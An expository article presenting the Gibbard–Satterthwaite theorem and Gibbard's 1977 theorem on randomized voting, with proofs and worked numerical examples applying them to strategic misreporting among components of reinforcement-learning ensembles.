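# The Gibbard–Satterthwaite Theorem and Gibbard's 1977 Theorem on Voting with Chance, Applied to Ensembles of Trained Policies

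## The two theorems and the systems they are applied to

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is a result in social choice theory, the study of rules that turn many people's preferences into one decision. It covers voting rules that always pick a single winner without using chance. If at least three options can win under such a rule, then either one fixed voter always gets their first choice, or some voter can sometimes do better by misstating their preferences. The American philosopher Allan Gibbard proved this in 1973, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved it independently in *Strategy-proofness and Arrow's conditions* (1975). Gibbard's *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (1977) covers rules in which chance helps settle the outcome, and shows that only a narrow class of them avoids both problems.

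Some AI systems choose actions by something like an election, in which several trained policies each propose an action or score all the available ones, and a fixed rule combines the results. *Unifying Ensemble Methods for Q-learning via Social Choice Theory* (Chourasia and Singla, 2019) treats the trained components as voters, the actions as candidates, and each component's numerical estimates as its ballot. If the theorems carry over, almost any such system gives one of its components an incentive to misreport. But both theorems make assumptions about voters, some of which people meet far more clearly than neural networks do.

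### Policies, Q-values and ensembles

In reinforcement learning, a system learns a policy by trial and error. The policy gives an action, or a probability distribution over actions, for each state the system can be in. A reward function assigns a number to each step, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total. Each step of delay usually multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.

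A Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the expected total discounted reward for a component after it takes action a in state s. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) gives the example of a corridor of three cells, where entering the right-hand cell earns a reward of 1. Each attempted step succeeds with probability 0.8, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The Q-value of moving right is about 0.98 in the middle cell and about 0.86 in the left-hand cell, which is one step further from the reward.

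A Q-value depends on an assumption about who picks the later actions. The standard Q-learning update assumes that the component will get the action it values most at every later step, which is usually false inside a group. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, met this problem when they trained a single agent to act on several moral theories, each with its own reward function. The standard update would have made each theory's Q-values unrealistically optimistic, so they used on-policy values, which are computed on the assumption that the combined policy picks every later action.

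An ensemble is a set of trained policies or value functions that jointly choose one action. Each member is a component, and the aggregator is the fixed rule that turns the components' outputs into an action or a lottery over actions. The components may have the same reward function or different ones. In Chourasia and Singla's ensembles, all ten components learn from the same reward and differ only in their estimates of it, so their disagreements come from estimation errors. In Ecoffet and Lehman's agent, a utilitarian and a rule-following component have different reward functions and would still disagree if both had perfect estimates.

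Three aggregators cover most designs:

- Action voting counts each component's favourite action and carries out the one with the most votes.
- Value averaging takes the mean of the components' Q-values for each action and carries out the action with the highest mean, argmax over a of (1/k) Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, a) for k components.
- A policy mixture draws the action at random from a weighted mix of the components' action distributions, π(a|s) = Σᵢ wᵢ πᵢ(a|s), with weights wᵢ that add up to one.

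Each has variants. Rank voting scores every action by its place in each component's order, and some systems draw one component and let it act alone for a whole episode (one complete run at the task). *Multiple Weaks Win Single Strong* (2025) lists voting, weighted aggregation and summed action probabilities among the usual methods, criticizes them as static, and proposes having a large language model select and combine the agents as conditions change. The choice of aggregator matters a good deal even when nobody suspects the components of acting strategically. On one maze puzzle with locked doors, where a perfect score is close to 1, Chourasia and Singla measured 0.10 for value averaging, 0.53 for action voting and 0.90 for drawing one component per episode. They attribute such differences to exploration, since a varied ensemble tries more things during training.

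### A running example

Suppose three components, A, B and C, must jointly choose one of three actions, x, y or z, in a single state. Their on-policy values are as follows.

| Component | x | y | z | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 0 | x, y, z |
| B | 0 | 7 | 10 | z, y, x |
| C | 4 | 10 | 0 | y, x, z |
| Mean | 4.67 | 7.67 | 3.33 | |

Value averaging picks y, which no component ranks last. Under action voting, each action gets one vote, so the winner depends on the tie-break; if ties go to the alphabetically first action, x wins. An equal-weight policy mixture, in which each component puts all its probability on its top-ranked action, carries out each action with probability one third. The tie-break is part of the aggregator. Gibbard insists on this for voting in general. He argues that it makes no sense to ask whether a voter can exploit a rule that allows ties until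 we specify what happens after a tie, and that if chance breaks the tie, the rule's real outcomes are lotteries.

The table assumes that its numbers share a common scale. If A's designer had counted reward in units a tenth the size, A's row would read 100, 60, 0. The order of A's values and the proportions between them would be the same, but the means would be 34.67 for x and 25.67 for y, so value averaging would switch to x. Ecoffet and Lehman make the same point about one theory that measures in "utils" and another in "micro-utils". Counting votes removes this distortion, and *Off-Policy Reward Shaping with Ensembles* (2015) gives this as an advantage of voting schemes over combining the values themselves.

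### Rankings, reports and manipulation

An option is one of the mutually exclusive outcomes the aggregator chooses among. In the example the options are single actions, but they could also be whole courses of action. A ranking orders the options from best to worst, with no ties. A report is whatever a component submits to the aggregator: a vote, a ranking, a list of values or a distribution over actions. A profile is the list of all the components' rankings, or of all their reports, at one decision.

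A component manipulates an aggregator when it submits a report that differs from its true preferences and thereby gets an outcome it prefers. In the example, under action voting with ties going to x, honest votes give x, which B values at 0. If B votes for y instead of z, y wins by two votes to one, and B values y at 7. Here "prefers" means only that y ranks higher in B's order. The definition does not depend on whether anything in B would lead it to cast that vote.

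An aggregator is strategy-proof if no component can ever gain by manipulation, whatever the others report. In Demuynck's (2026) lecture notes, *Gibbard Satterthwaite theorem*, this condition must hold for every voter at every profile, so a single profile where a voter can gain by manipulation violates it. An aggregator can therefore fail to be strategy-proof even if opportunities for beneficial manipulation are rare, have small effects, or are hard for any component to find. A component facing a strategy-proof aggregator has no use for information about the others.

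An aggregator is dictatorial if it always picks the favourite option of one fixed component. Dictatorial rules are trivially strategy-proof because the dictator gets its favourite by reporting honestly, and the other components' reports have no effect.

### What the theorems establish

As Gibbard later summarized the 1973 and 1975 result, any rule that selects a single option from ranked ballots without using chance is manipulable, dictatorial, or restricted to at most two possible outcomes. Demuynck states the result using unanimity, the condition that an option wins whenever every voter ranks it first. Given three or more options, a rule that is both unanimous and strategy-proof must be dictatorial. Kenneth Arrow's earlier impossibility theorem concerned rules that produce a complete group ranking, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that an impossibility remains even when a rule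 only has to choose a winner.

Garrido-Merchán's statement includes the condition that voters neither make nor receive payments that depend on their reports, which short versions tend to leave out. Gibbard's 1973 paper also covers what he called game forms, which are rules that map freely chosen messages of any kind, not only rankings, to outcomes. His result therefore covers value averaging, where the reports are lists of numbers.

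The 1977 theorem covers rules that take ranked reports and return a lottery, which assigns a probability to each option. Gibbard proved that every strategy-proof rule of this kind is a probability mixture of unilateral and duple schemes. The outcome of a unilateral scheme depends only on the report of one fixed component. A duple scheme can select only one of two fixed options. Drawing one ballot at random and carrying out its first choice is a mixture of unilateral schemes. Drawing two options at random and holding a majority vote between them is a mixture of duple schemes. Both rules are strategy-proof, but Gibbard presents both as unattractive.

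If there are at least three options and a strategy-proof rule must also give no chance to any option that every voter ranks below the same other option, the rule must be a random dictatorship, which draws one voter with fixed probabilities and carries out that voter's favourite. Lederer (2025) notes in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* that, as a consequence, drawing a voter with equal probabilities is the only strategy-proof rule that treats all voters alike and respects a unanimous first choice.

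Researchers have already brought these results into machine learning, but with different voters. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) studies human labelers whose judgments steer a model's training. It uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to show that any strategy-proof training method has a worst-case expected shortfall of at least (k − 1)/k with k labelers, or two-thirds with three. *Policy Aggregation* (2024) uses voting rules to derive one policy from several agents' reward functions, and only conjectures that a similar impossibility holds there. Human labelers clearly have opinions and can lie about them, but it is not obvious that either is true of a trained component.

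### The hypotheses

A designer can check the conditions on the aggregator by reading its code: whether it uses chance, whether it attaches payments to reports, and whether reports are rankings or numbers. The 1977 theorem also requires rankings without ties, while the earlier theorem holds with or without ties. The conditions below are harder to check because they depend on the components or on the situation where the system acts.

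1. Each component has preferences over the options. The theorems start from a ranking for each voter and are indifferent to where it came from. A Q-function yields an order of the actions on paper, but it is a further claim that the component is disposed to bring about the outcomes at the top of that order.

2. At least three options can result. What counts is the number of options that some combination of reports would select. If a robot has fifty possible actions and its aggregator only ever chooses between stopping and going on, the number is two.

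3. Any ranking is possible. Three options allow six rankings, so three components allow 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 profiles, and the theorems require the rule to behave well at every one of them. The example uses three of the six rankings. If training could never produce some of the others, the proofs may lose a profile that they need.

4. Each component freely chooses its report. It must be able to submit something other than its true preferences, and what it stands to gain must be able to influence what it submits. Ecoffet and Lehman point out that a designer can in principle compute a trained component's preferences directly, where a human voter's have to be coaxed out. In *Policy Aggregation* the obstacle is of another kind. If the system infers the reward functions from observed behaviour, an agent that wanted to misreport would have to act out the lie.

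5. For the 1977 theorem only, components judge lotteries by expected utility. The worth of a lottery p to a component with utilities U is the sum of p(a)U(a) over the options. A ranking alone does not settle such comparisons. In the example A prefers its middle option for certain (6) to an even chance of its best and worst (5), while C, whose middle option is worth 4, prefers the gamble. Gibbard counts a rule as manipulable if a lie would pay under even one set of utilities that fits the voter's ranking.

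When one of these hypotheses fails, the theorem does not apply, but the system may still be vulnerable to exaggeration. Removing z from the example leaves only two options, so hypothesis 2 fails. Action voting between x and y is then strategy-proof, since voting for the less-liked of two actions can never help. Under value averaging, however, exaggeration can still help. The honest totals are 14 for x and 23 for y, but if A reports 20 for x and 0 for y, the totals become 24 and 17. Then x wins, which is worth 10 to A, instead of y, which is worth 6.

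Weakening a hypothesis can also leave an aggregator open to manipulation by some components but not others. Lederer studies rules that must remove the incentive to lie only for voters with certain utility functions. One of his rules picks an option with certainty when all but one of the voters rank it first, and otherwise draws a voter at random. A voter gains nothing by lying under this rule if the gap between their best and second-best options is at least as large as the gap between second-best and worst. C meets that condition, with gaps of 6 and 4, but A (4 and 6) and B (3 and 7) do not. Honest reports in the example lead to the random draw, which is worth 5.67 to B. B can do better by ranking y first, which makes y certain and is worth 7. If C ranked x first to make x certain, it would get 4, less than the 4.67 it expects from the draw. Lederer also shows that, with four or more options,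 a rule that always elects the option able to beat each of the others in a head-to-head majority vote remains manipulable even under very narrow sets of utility functions, provided that those sets satisfy a mild symmetry condition.

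## Why deterministic voting and value averaging can be manipulated

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem stated formally

Take k components and a finite set O of at least three options. Each component i submits a strict ranking Rᵢ of the options, and R = (R₁, …, Rₖ) is the resulting profile. An aggregator f picks one winner, f(R), for every possible profile. The theorem makes two assumptions about f:

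- f is onto, meaning that every option in O wins at some profile.
- f is strategy-proof. If component i replaces Rᵢ with another ranking while the other reports stay the same, then either the winner does not change or Rᵢ ranks the original winner above the new one.

The conclusion is that f is dictatorial.

The first assumption can be relaxed to allow for actions that the aggregator never picks. The theorem still applies if at least three options can win, because the position of an option u that can never win doesn't affect the result. Suppose that moving u within one component's ranking changed the winner from a to b. The component ranks a and b in the same order before and after the move, so it would gain by reporting one of the two rankings when the other is true. Strategy-proofness rules this out, so we can delete u from every ranking.

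### Proof

The steps below follow Reny (2001), *Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem*. They first show that strategy-proofness restricts how the aggregator's output can change when rankings change, then use this restriction to find the dictator.

A rule is monotonic if, whenever option a wins and one component changes its ranking without moving any option from below a to above it, a still wins. Every strategy-proof rule is monotonic. To prove this, suppose that a different option b wins after the change. If the old ranking put b above a, a component with that true ranking would gain by submitting the new one. If the old ranking put a above b, the new one does too, so a component whose true ranking is the new one would gain by submitting the old one. Both cases contradict strategy-proofness. If several components change their rankings, the same argument applies to them one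 at a time.

It follows that if a wins and one component raises b past a, the new winner is either a or b. If some other option c won after the change, lowering b back would put no new option above c, so by monotonicity c, not a, would have won before the change.

Monotonicity also gives unanimity, meaning that an option wins whenever every component ranks it first. Every option a wins at some profile, because f is onto. If we raise a to the top of every ranking in that profile, a still wins, and it keeps winning however we rearrange the options below it. It follows that if every component ranks c above b, then b cannot win. Otherwise we could raise c to the top of every ranking without putting anything new above b, and b would still win, which contradicts unanimity. Conversely, a rule that is monotonic and unanimous is onto and strategy-proof, according to *A Topological Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite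 Theorem* (2023).

To find the dictator, pick any two options a and b, and start from a profile where every component ranks a first and b last. By unanimity, a wins. Raise b one place at a time to the top of component 1's ranking, then component 2's, and so on. Once every component ranks b first, b wins. The winner can only change when b passes a in some component's ranking, and it can only change to b. Let p be the component whose ranking is being changed when b becomes the winner. Profiles 1 and 2 in the table show the rankings just before and just after this change, from best to worst, with dots for the remaining options.

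| Profile | Components before p | Component p | Components after p | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b, a, … | a, b, … | a, …, b | a |
| 2 | b, a, … | b, a, … | a, …, b | b |
| 3 | b, …, a | a, b, … | …, a, b | a |
| 4 | b, …, a | b, a, … | …, a, b | b |
| 5 | …, c, b, a | a, c, b, … | …, c, a, b | a |
| 6 | …, c, b, a | a, c, b, … | …, c, b, a | a |

Profiles 3 and 4 match profiles 1 and 2, except that the components other than p rank a lower. Going from profile 2 to profile 4 puts nothing new above b, so b still wins. Profile 3 differs from profile 4 only in p's order of a and b, so its winner is a or b. If b won at profile 3, monotonicity would make b win at profile 1 too, but a wins there, so a must win at profile 3.

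Profile 5 brings in another option, c. It rearranges profile 3 without moving any option from below a to above it, so a still wins. In profile 6, the components after p also move b above a, so the winner must be a or b. Every component ranks c above b, so b cannot win, and the winner is a.

In profile 6, component p ranks a first and every other component ranks it last. The others can change their rankings in any way, and p can reorder the options below a, without any option moving from below a to above it. So a wins whenever p ranks it first.

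Since a could have been any option, every option has some component that can make it win by ranking it first. This must be the same component each time, because if p had this power over a and another component q had it over d, a profile where p ranks a first and q ranks d first would need two winners. So p is a dictator. The proof needs a third option, c, to rule out b in profile 6, so it doesn't apply when there are only two options. In that case, majority voting is strategy-proof and has no dictator.

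Reny shows that almost the same argument proves both the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem and Arrow's theorem. Gibbard's original proof relied on Arrow's theorem, while Satterthwaite's was direct. Demuynck proves the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem for two voters and extends it to larger groups by induction. In *Social Choice Theory in HOL*, Nipkow (2009) derives it from Arrow's theorem in formal logic and discusses gaps he found in published arguments.

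### Votes and ranks in the running example

In the running example, A's ranking is x, y, z, B's is z, y, x, and C's is y, x, z. Under action voting (plurality), if all three vote honestly, each option gets one vote and the tie goes to x. B prefers y to x, so it does better by voting for y, which then wins two votes to one. This violates monotonicity because B's change of report from z, y, x to y, z, x makes x lose, even though B ranks x last in both.

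A different tie-break would make the vote manipulable under different rankings instead. If ties went to y, y would win the honest vote and no component could gain by misreporting. But if A's ranking were x, z, y, honest votes would still tie and y would win. A would then gain by voting z, because it ranks y last.

The Borda count uses whole rankings. With three actions, it gives two points for first place, one for second and none for third. When all reports are honest, x gets 3 points, y gets 4 and z gets 2, so y wins. If A instead reports x, z, y, then y loses a point and z gains one. All three actions then have 3 points, and x wins the tie. A values x at 10, y at 6 and z at 0, so it gains by falsely ranking z above y.

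### Gibbard's theorem for reports of any kind

The theorem proved above does not directly cover components that submit Q-values, which contain more information than a ranking because they also show how much better one action is than another. Gibbard's 1973 theorem on game forms does cover them, and it implies that this extra information does not make a strategy-proof rule possible.

In a game form, each component i picks a message sᵢ from a set Sᵢ, and a function g turns the messages into one outcome, g(s₁, …, sₖ). As Vlek (2009), in *Allan Gibbard*, points out, a game form does not specify which message would be honest, so it makes no sense to call it manipulable until someone adds that. Gibbard used a condition that does not mention honesty:

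- A message is dominant for a component with certain preferences if it does at least as well as any other message, whatever the others send.
- A game form is straightforward if every component has a dominant message for every preference ordering it could have.
- A component is a dictator if, for every possible outcome, it has a message that forces that outcome.

The theorem states that every straightforward game form with at least three possible outcomes has a dictator.

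Gibbard proved this using Arrow's theorem, but it also follows from the result above. For each component and each strict ranking, we choose a dominant message. We then define a rule f that takes a ranking from each component, replaces it with the corresponding dominant message, and applies g to the messages. The rule f is strategy-proof because the messages are dominant.

Every outcome of g is also an outcome of f. Suppose some messages produce y under g, and every component ranks y first. If we replace the messages one at a time with the dominant ones for these rankings, each replacement must give its component an outcome at least as good as y, so the outcome remains y. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, f has a dictator p.

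It remains to show that p is also a dictator in g, where the others can send any messages. Let p send its dominant message for a ranking with x first. Suppose the others could send messages that produce some other outcome, y. If we replace their messages one at a time with dominant ones for rankings with y first, the outcome remains y. But all the messages sent are now ones that f uses, so p's favourite, x, must win. This is a contradiction, so p can force x.

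Value averaging is a game form where each message is a list of numbers. It has no dictator, because large enough numbers from the other components can outweigh any report. With three or more actions, it therefore cannot be straightforward. Defining manipulation also requires a definition of honesty. *On the Manipulability of Voting Systems* (Durand, Mathieu and Noirie, 2012) uses a "sincerity function", which maps a voter's utilities to the honest ballot. When a rule adds up scores, the honest ballot is the list of utilities itself. No sincerity function would make value averaging strategy-proof, because honest messages would then be dominant and the theorem would require a dictator.

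The converse of Gibbard's theorem is false, because a rule with a dictator can still be manipulated. Suppose one component can either choose the action or let the others decide by Borda count. That component is a dictator, but the others can gain by misreporting their preferences when it lets them decide.

### Summed values

Averaging the components' values picks the same action as adding them, so this example uses sums, which are easier to follow. A's exaggeration in the two-action case also works with all three actions, where the honest totals are 14 for x, 23 for y and 10 for z. A only needs to report 20 for x instead of 10, which raises x's total to 24 and makes it win. A's true value for x is 4 higher than its value for y, but B and C together give y 13 more than x, so any report from A that puts x at least 13 ahead of y has the same effect.

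C prefers y and can respond by reporting 12 for it instead of 10, which brings y to 25. A can then report 22 for x, and so on. However large a gap A reports, the others could submit values that favour y over x by slightly more, and then A would have done better with a larger gap. So A has no dominant report, because reported values have no upper limit and, unlike in a vote, there is no largest possible exaggeration.

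### Limited and rescaled values

Limiting the scores that voters can report can prevent some manipulation, but not all of it. Durand and colleagues suggest minimum and maximum scores to prevent obvious cheating. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen (2013), in *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting*, rescale every voter's scores to run from 0 for the worst option to 1 for the best, and note that adding them up is still not strategy-proof. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, use the same rescaling and derive their rule from weakened versions of Arrow's axioms. This derivation supports the rule as a way of comparing honest preferences, but the rule does not remove the incentive to misreport.

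In the running example, every component's values already run from 0 to 10, so rescaling to that range doesn't change the honest totals. It does block A's exaggeration, because A needs a gap of 13 and can report a gap of at most 10. But if C's values were 9, 10 and 0 for x, y and z, the honest totals would be 19, 23 and 10, and y would still win. A could then report 0 for y instead of 6, which would lower y's total to 17 and make x win.

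For other values of C, A would gain by overstating y instead. If C's values were 0, 6 and 10, the honest totals would be 10, 19 and 20, and z, A's worst action, would win. By reporting 8 for y, A would raise y's total to 21 and make it win. A needs to report at most 2 for y to get x in the first case and at least 7 to avoid z in the second, so no single report works in both. Even with a fixed range, then, A's best report depends on the others' reports and is not always the most extreme one. Similarly, *Overstating* describes how strategic voters overstate their preferences in equilibrium in large elections but need not in small electorates, which include most ensembles.

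Another remedy is to give every component's report the same variance by subtracting the report's mean from each value and dividing by the standard deviation. Ecoffet and Lehman use a version of this in their variance voting, following work on moral uncertainty by Cotton-Barratt and MacAskill. Multiplying a report by a positive number then has no effect, so A gains nothing by submitting (1000, 600, 0) instead of (10, 6, 0). However, A can still change the proportions between its values. The table gives the rescaled totals for two versions of C, with B reporting honestly in both.

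| C's values (x, y, z) | A's report (x, y, z) | x | y | z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 10, 0 | 10, 6, 0 (honest) | −0.38 | 1.78 | −1.40 | y |
| 4, 10, 0 | 10, 0, 5 | −0.29 | 0.39 | −0.10 | y |
| 9, 10, 0 | 10, 6, 0 (honest) | 0.38 | 1.30 | −1.67 | y |
| 9, 10, 0 | 10, 0, 5 | 0.47 | −0.09 | −0.37 | x |

In the original example, no component can gain on its own. C's favourite already wins. A would need a gap of 3.13 between its rescaled values for x and y to make x win, and B would need a gap of 3.89 between z and y to make z win. Neither is possible, because the largest gap between two of three rescaled values is √6, or about 2.45, which a component reaches by placing the third value exactly halfway between the other two, as in (10, 0, 5).

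When C values x at 9, A needs a gap of only 1.89 for x to win. Reporting honestly gives a gap of 0.97, but reporting (10, 0, 5) raises it to 2.45, so x wins. This report falsely ranks z above y. A could instead report (10, 0, 0), which reverses no pair of actions and still makes x win, by 0.65 to 0.43.

Rescaling also limits how far the components can escalate. After A's lie, x wins, which B values at 0. B can respond by reporting (0, 10, 5), which exactly cancels A's report, so C's values decide and y wins again. No component can then gain by changing only its own report, so the three reports form a Nash equilibrium. Two of them are false, but the outcome is the same as under honesty. Lying need not lead to a bad outcome in other settings either. In *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism*, Sobel studies agents who divide goods under Dhillon and Mertens's rule and can misreport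 their utilities. He finds that the allocations of a certain kind of competitive market with equal incomes are all Nash equilibrium outcomes.

The limit on exaggeration loosens as the number of actions grows. With m actions, the largest possible gap between two of them is √(2m), which is 10 for fifty actions. A component achieves it by reporting that all the other actions are equally good and halfway between the two. Ecoffet and Lehman average the variance over all the states the agent encounters, which loosens the limit further in rare states. If a component reported indifference everywhere except in a state that makes up 1% of those encountered, its gaps there could be ten times as large, but it would have no influence elsewhere. So rescaling limits how much a component can exaggerate but does not make the rule strategy-proof.

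### Uncertainty and the choice of rule

Value averaging can reward exaggeration even when the components cannot see each other's reports. *A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility* (2023) considers a weaker requirement than strategy-proofness, under which honesty only has to be best on average, given a voter's beliefs about the others and assuming that they are honest. It shows that any efficient rule meeting this requirement is dictatorial. A rule is efficient here if, before the voters learn their preferences, no other rule would raise some voters' expected utility without lowering that of others. In the paper's setting, efficiency amounts to maximizing a weighted sum of utilities, and honesty fails because voters can gain by exaggerating.

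Rules also differ in how often manipulation is possible. Durand and colleagues simulated 38 network operators choosing routes for internet traffic, with each operator's utility equal to its profit or loss from a route. They compared adding up the operators' utilities with single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places and passes its ballots to the voters' next choices. Single transferable vote was much more resistant to manipulation, including by groups of operators acting together. Although it ignores the size of the operators' profits, it also chose routes close to the economic optimum, whether or not the operators tried to cheat. Adding up utilities finds the exact optimum when everyone is honest.

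## What changes when the choice is partly random

Action voting and value averaging always pick the same action given the same reports. An aggregator can also use chance, either to break ties or to decide the whole outcome.

Using chance only for ties doesn't remove the incentive to misreport. Suppose action voting settles ties by lot instead of alphabetically. In the running example the honest votes tie, so the result is a lottery that gives each action probability one third and is worth 5.67 to B. If B votes for y instead of z, y wins for certain, which is worth 7 to B. A can also gain by switching its vote to y, which is worth 6 to it, while the lottery is worth 5.33. *The Manipulation of Social Choice Mechanisms that Do Not Leave "Too Much" to Chance* (Barberà, 1977) proves more generally that a rule that satisfies a unanimity condition and does not leave too much to chance is either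 dictatorial or "uniformly manipulable".

Larger amounts of chance can make honesty optimal. Under the Borda count, x, y and z get 3, 4 and 2 points, and voter A gains by falsely ranking z above y. If the points are instead lottery tickets and one draw picks the winner, the probabilities are 3/9, 4/9 and 2/9. The same lie then moves one ticket from y, which A values at 6, to z, which A values at 0. A loses 0.67 in expected value, and x is no more likely to win because it still has three tickets. Gibbard quotes a scheme of this type from Richard Zeckhauser, who believed that only variants of drawing a random voter could get voters to rank honestly. Gibbard gave a majority vote between two randomly drawn options as a counterexample.

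### Gibbard's theorem of 1977

Gibbard calls a rule that turns strict rankings into a lottery a decision scheme. We write d(a, R) for the probability that scheme d gives option a at profile R. Strategy-proofness here means that no lie pays under any utilities that fit the true ranking. If d is strategy-proof, the theorem makes it a mixture of unilateral and duple schemes:

d(a, R) = α₁d₁(a, R) + … + αₘdₘ(a, R)

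The weights α are positive, add up to one and do not depend on the reports. So any strategy-proof scheme is equivalent to drawing one of the schemes d₁ to dₘ with fixed probabilities and then applying the one drawn. Depending on the draw, either one component has all the influence or only two options are possible.

The converse is false, because some unilateral and duple schemes reward lying. A unilateral scheme might always pick the option A ranks last, and a duple scheme might choose between x and y by letting the minority win. Gibbard therefore gives a stronger version of the theorem with two further conditions.

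- A scheme is localized if a component cannot change the total probability of its top few options by reordering them among themselves, or by reordering the options below them. Equivalently, when a component switches two neighbouring options in its ranking, only the probabilities of those two can change.
- A scheme is nonperverse if moving an option up in a ranking never lowers its probability.

A decision scheme is strategy-proof if and only if it is a probability mixture of schemes that are each localized, nonperverse, and either unilateral or duple. Action voting with ties settled by lot is not localized, because when B swaps its top two choices, z and y, the probability of x falls from one third to zero, although B ranks x last both times.

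### How the proof works

Gibbard first shows that a scheme is strategy-proof exactly when it is localized and nonperverse. Suppose a component can raise the total probability of its top few options by ε by reordering options only within that group and within the rest. Gibbard picks utilities that put every option in the top group near 1 and every other option near 0, with differences smaller than ε inside each group. A component with these utilities gains by submitting the false ranking, because the extra probability on the top group outweighs any loss within the groups. If the reordering lowers the total instead, a component whose true ranking is the new one gains by submitting the old one.

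If a localized scheme is perverse, then for some options x and y, lifting y over x moves probability from y to x, so a component that prefers x gains by lifting y. Conversely, if a scheme is localized and nonperverse, no component can gain by reporting a false ranking. A component can turn its true ranking into any false one through a series of switches, each lifting an option over a neighbour that the component prefers. In such a scheme, each switch either has no effect or moves probability from the better option to the worse one.

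The effect of each switch can therefore be described by one number, the probability that moves from x to y when component k lifts y over x. Suppose another component, j, switches a different pair of options. The two pairs share at most one option, so at least one of x and y lies outside j's pair. j's switch cannot affect that option's probability, whether it comes before or after k's switch, so k's switch moves the same amount of probability in either order. That amount can depend only on k's own ranking and on how each of the other components orders x and y. Gibbard shows that it is the sum of two terms, one depending on how all the components order x and y, and the other on k's ranking alone.

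Gibbard can then split the scheme into parts. For each switch by component k, he finds the smallest probability it moves across all the reports the other components could submit. These minimums define a unilateral scheme for k. Any probability that options keep even when every component ranks them last forms a constant scheme, which also counts as unilateral. After he subtracts these parts, the effect of a switch depends only on how the components order the two options involved. The remainder therefore splits into duple schemes, one for each pair of options.

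In another of Gibbard's examples, a coin flip decides between drawing a random ballot and holding a majority vote on a random pair. If B switches its first choice from z to y and ranks z second, it always moves 1/6 of the probability from z to y, because the coin selects the random ballot half the time and B's ballot is drawn in a third of those cases. B moves another 1/6 if A and C disagree about y and z, because B's vote then decides the majority whenever that pair is drawn. The first 1/6 comes from B's unilateral scheme and the second from the duple scheme for y and z.

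### What efficiency rules out

A mixture of unilateral and duple schemes can select an option that every component likes less than some other option. For example, if all three components rank y first, a majority vote on a random pair still has a one-third chance of being between x and z, and so of selecting one of them. With three or more options, random dictatorships are the only strategy-proof schemes that never select such an option. Gibbard credits this corollary to Hugo Sonnenschein.

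To prove this, suppose the mixture includes a duple scheme for x and y. If every component ranks a third option above both, x and y must each have probability zero, but the duple scheme would still select one of them. So the mixture cannot include a duple scheme. Now suppose it includes a unilateral scheme that depends only on k's report, and k prefers x to y. If every other component also prefers x to y, y must have probability zero, so the scheme cannot select y. The scheme ignores the other reports, so it cannot select y whatever the other components prefer. The same holds for every pair, so the scheme must always select k's favourite.

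Random dictatorship never picks an outcome that everyone likes less than some other outcome, but it can still produce a lottery that everyone likes less than some other lottery. In the running example, drawing a component with equal probabilities has an expected value of 5.33 for A, 5.67 for B and 4.67 for C. Carrying out y for certain is worth 6, 7 and 10 to them, respectively, so all three prefer it to the draw.

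A second corollary shows that a strategy-proof scheme on three or more options must be dictatorial if it never returns a lottery that every component would give up for the same other lottery. Gibbard's proof starts from a random dictatorship that lets component k decide with any probability α strictly between 0 and 1. Let k value x at 1 and z at 0, while the others value z at 1 and x at 0. The draw is worth α to k and 1 − α to each of the others. If k values y at slightly more than α, and the others value it at slightly more than 1 − α, everyone prefers getting y for certain. For example, if there are two components with equal chances, the draw is worth 0.5 to each, so both would prefer a certain option worth 0.6.

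Dutta, Peters and Sen (2007) give a more extreme example in *Strategy-proof cardinal decision schemes*, with 1,000 voters and 1,001 options. Each voter has a different favourite, and all of them rank the remaining option second. A random dictatorship can never select this shared second choice. If every voter valued their favourite at 1, the shared second choice at 0.99 and everything else at 0, each would expect 0.001 from a random dictatorship and 0.99 from the shared second choice.

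These losses depend on the values as well as the rankings. If A valued y at 4 instead of 6, the draw would be worth 4.67 to A, and A would prefer the draw to a guaranteed y. Brandl, Brandt and Suksompong note in *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) that, when all rankings are strict, no other lottery beats a uniform random dictatorship for every set of utilities that fits the rankings. An aggregator that receives only rankings cannot determine whether everyone would prefer the compromise.

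The table compares three strategy-proof schemes with the certain choice of y. The last three columns give each component's expected value.

| Rule | x | y | z | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ballot | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 5.33 | 5.67 | 4.67 |
| Borda points as lottery tickets | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 6.00 | 5.33 | 5.78 |
| Majority vote on a random pair | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 | 7.33 | 4.67 | 8.00 |
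| y for certain | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6.00 | 7.00 | 10.00 |

In the random-pair scheme, y beats x with the votes of B and C and beats z with the votes of A and C, so x wins only when the draw pairs it with z. The scheme is much better than the random ballot for A and C, but worse for B, which ranks x last.

The scheme that draws a random pair of actions does much worse when there are many actions. With m actions, each has a 2/m chance of being in the pair. If all the components agreed on the best of fifty actions, that action would be chosen only 4% of the time. The Borda lottery gives it the same 4% chance, whereas a random dictatorship always chooses a unanimous favourite.

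### Ties in preference

Gibbard points out that the 1977 theorem fails if components can be indifferent between options, and his counterexample is a serial dictatorship. One fixed voter, the dictator, always gets a first choice. If several options tie for first place on the dictator's ballot, a second voter, the "prime henchman", picks among them. A fixed list settles any remaining ties, and neither voter can gain by lying.

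With three or more options, this rule is not a mixture of unilateral and duple schemes. Any duple scheme in the mixture would sometimes select an option that the dictator doesn't rank first, and so would any unilateral scheme controlled by someone else. The mixture could therefore contain only unilateral schemes controlled by the dictator, but then the henchman's ballot would never count.

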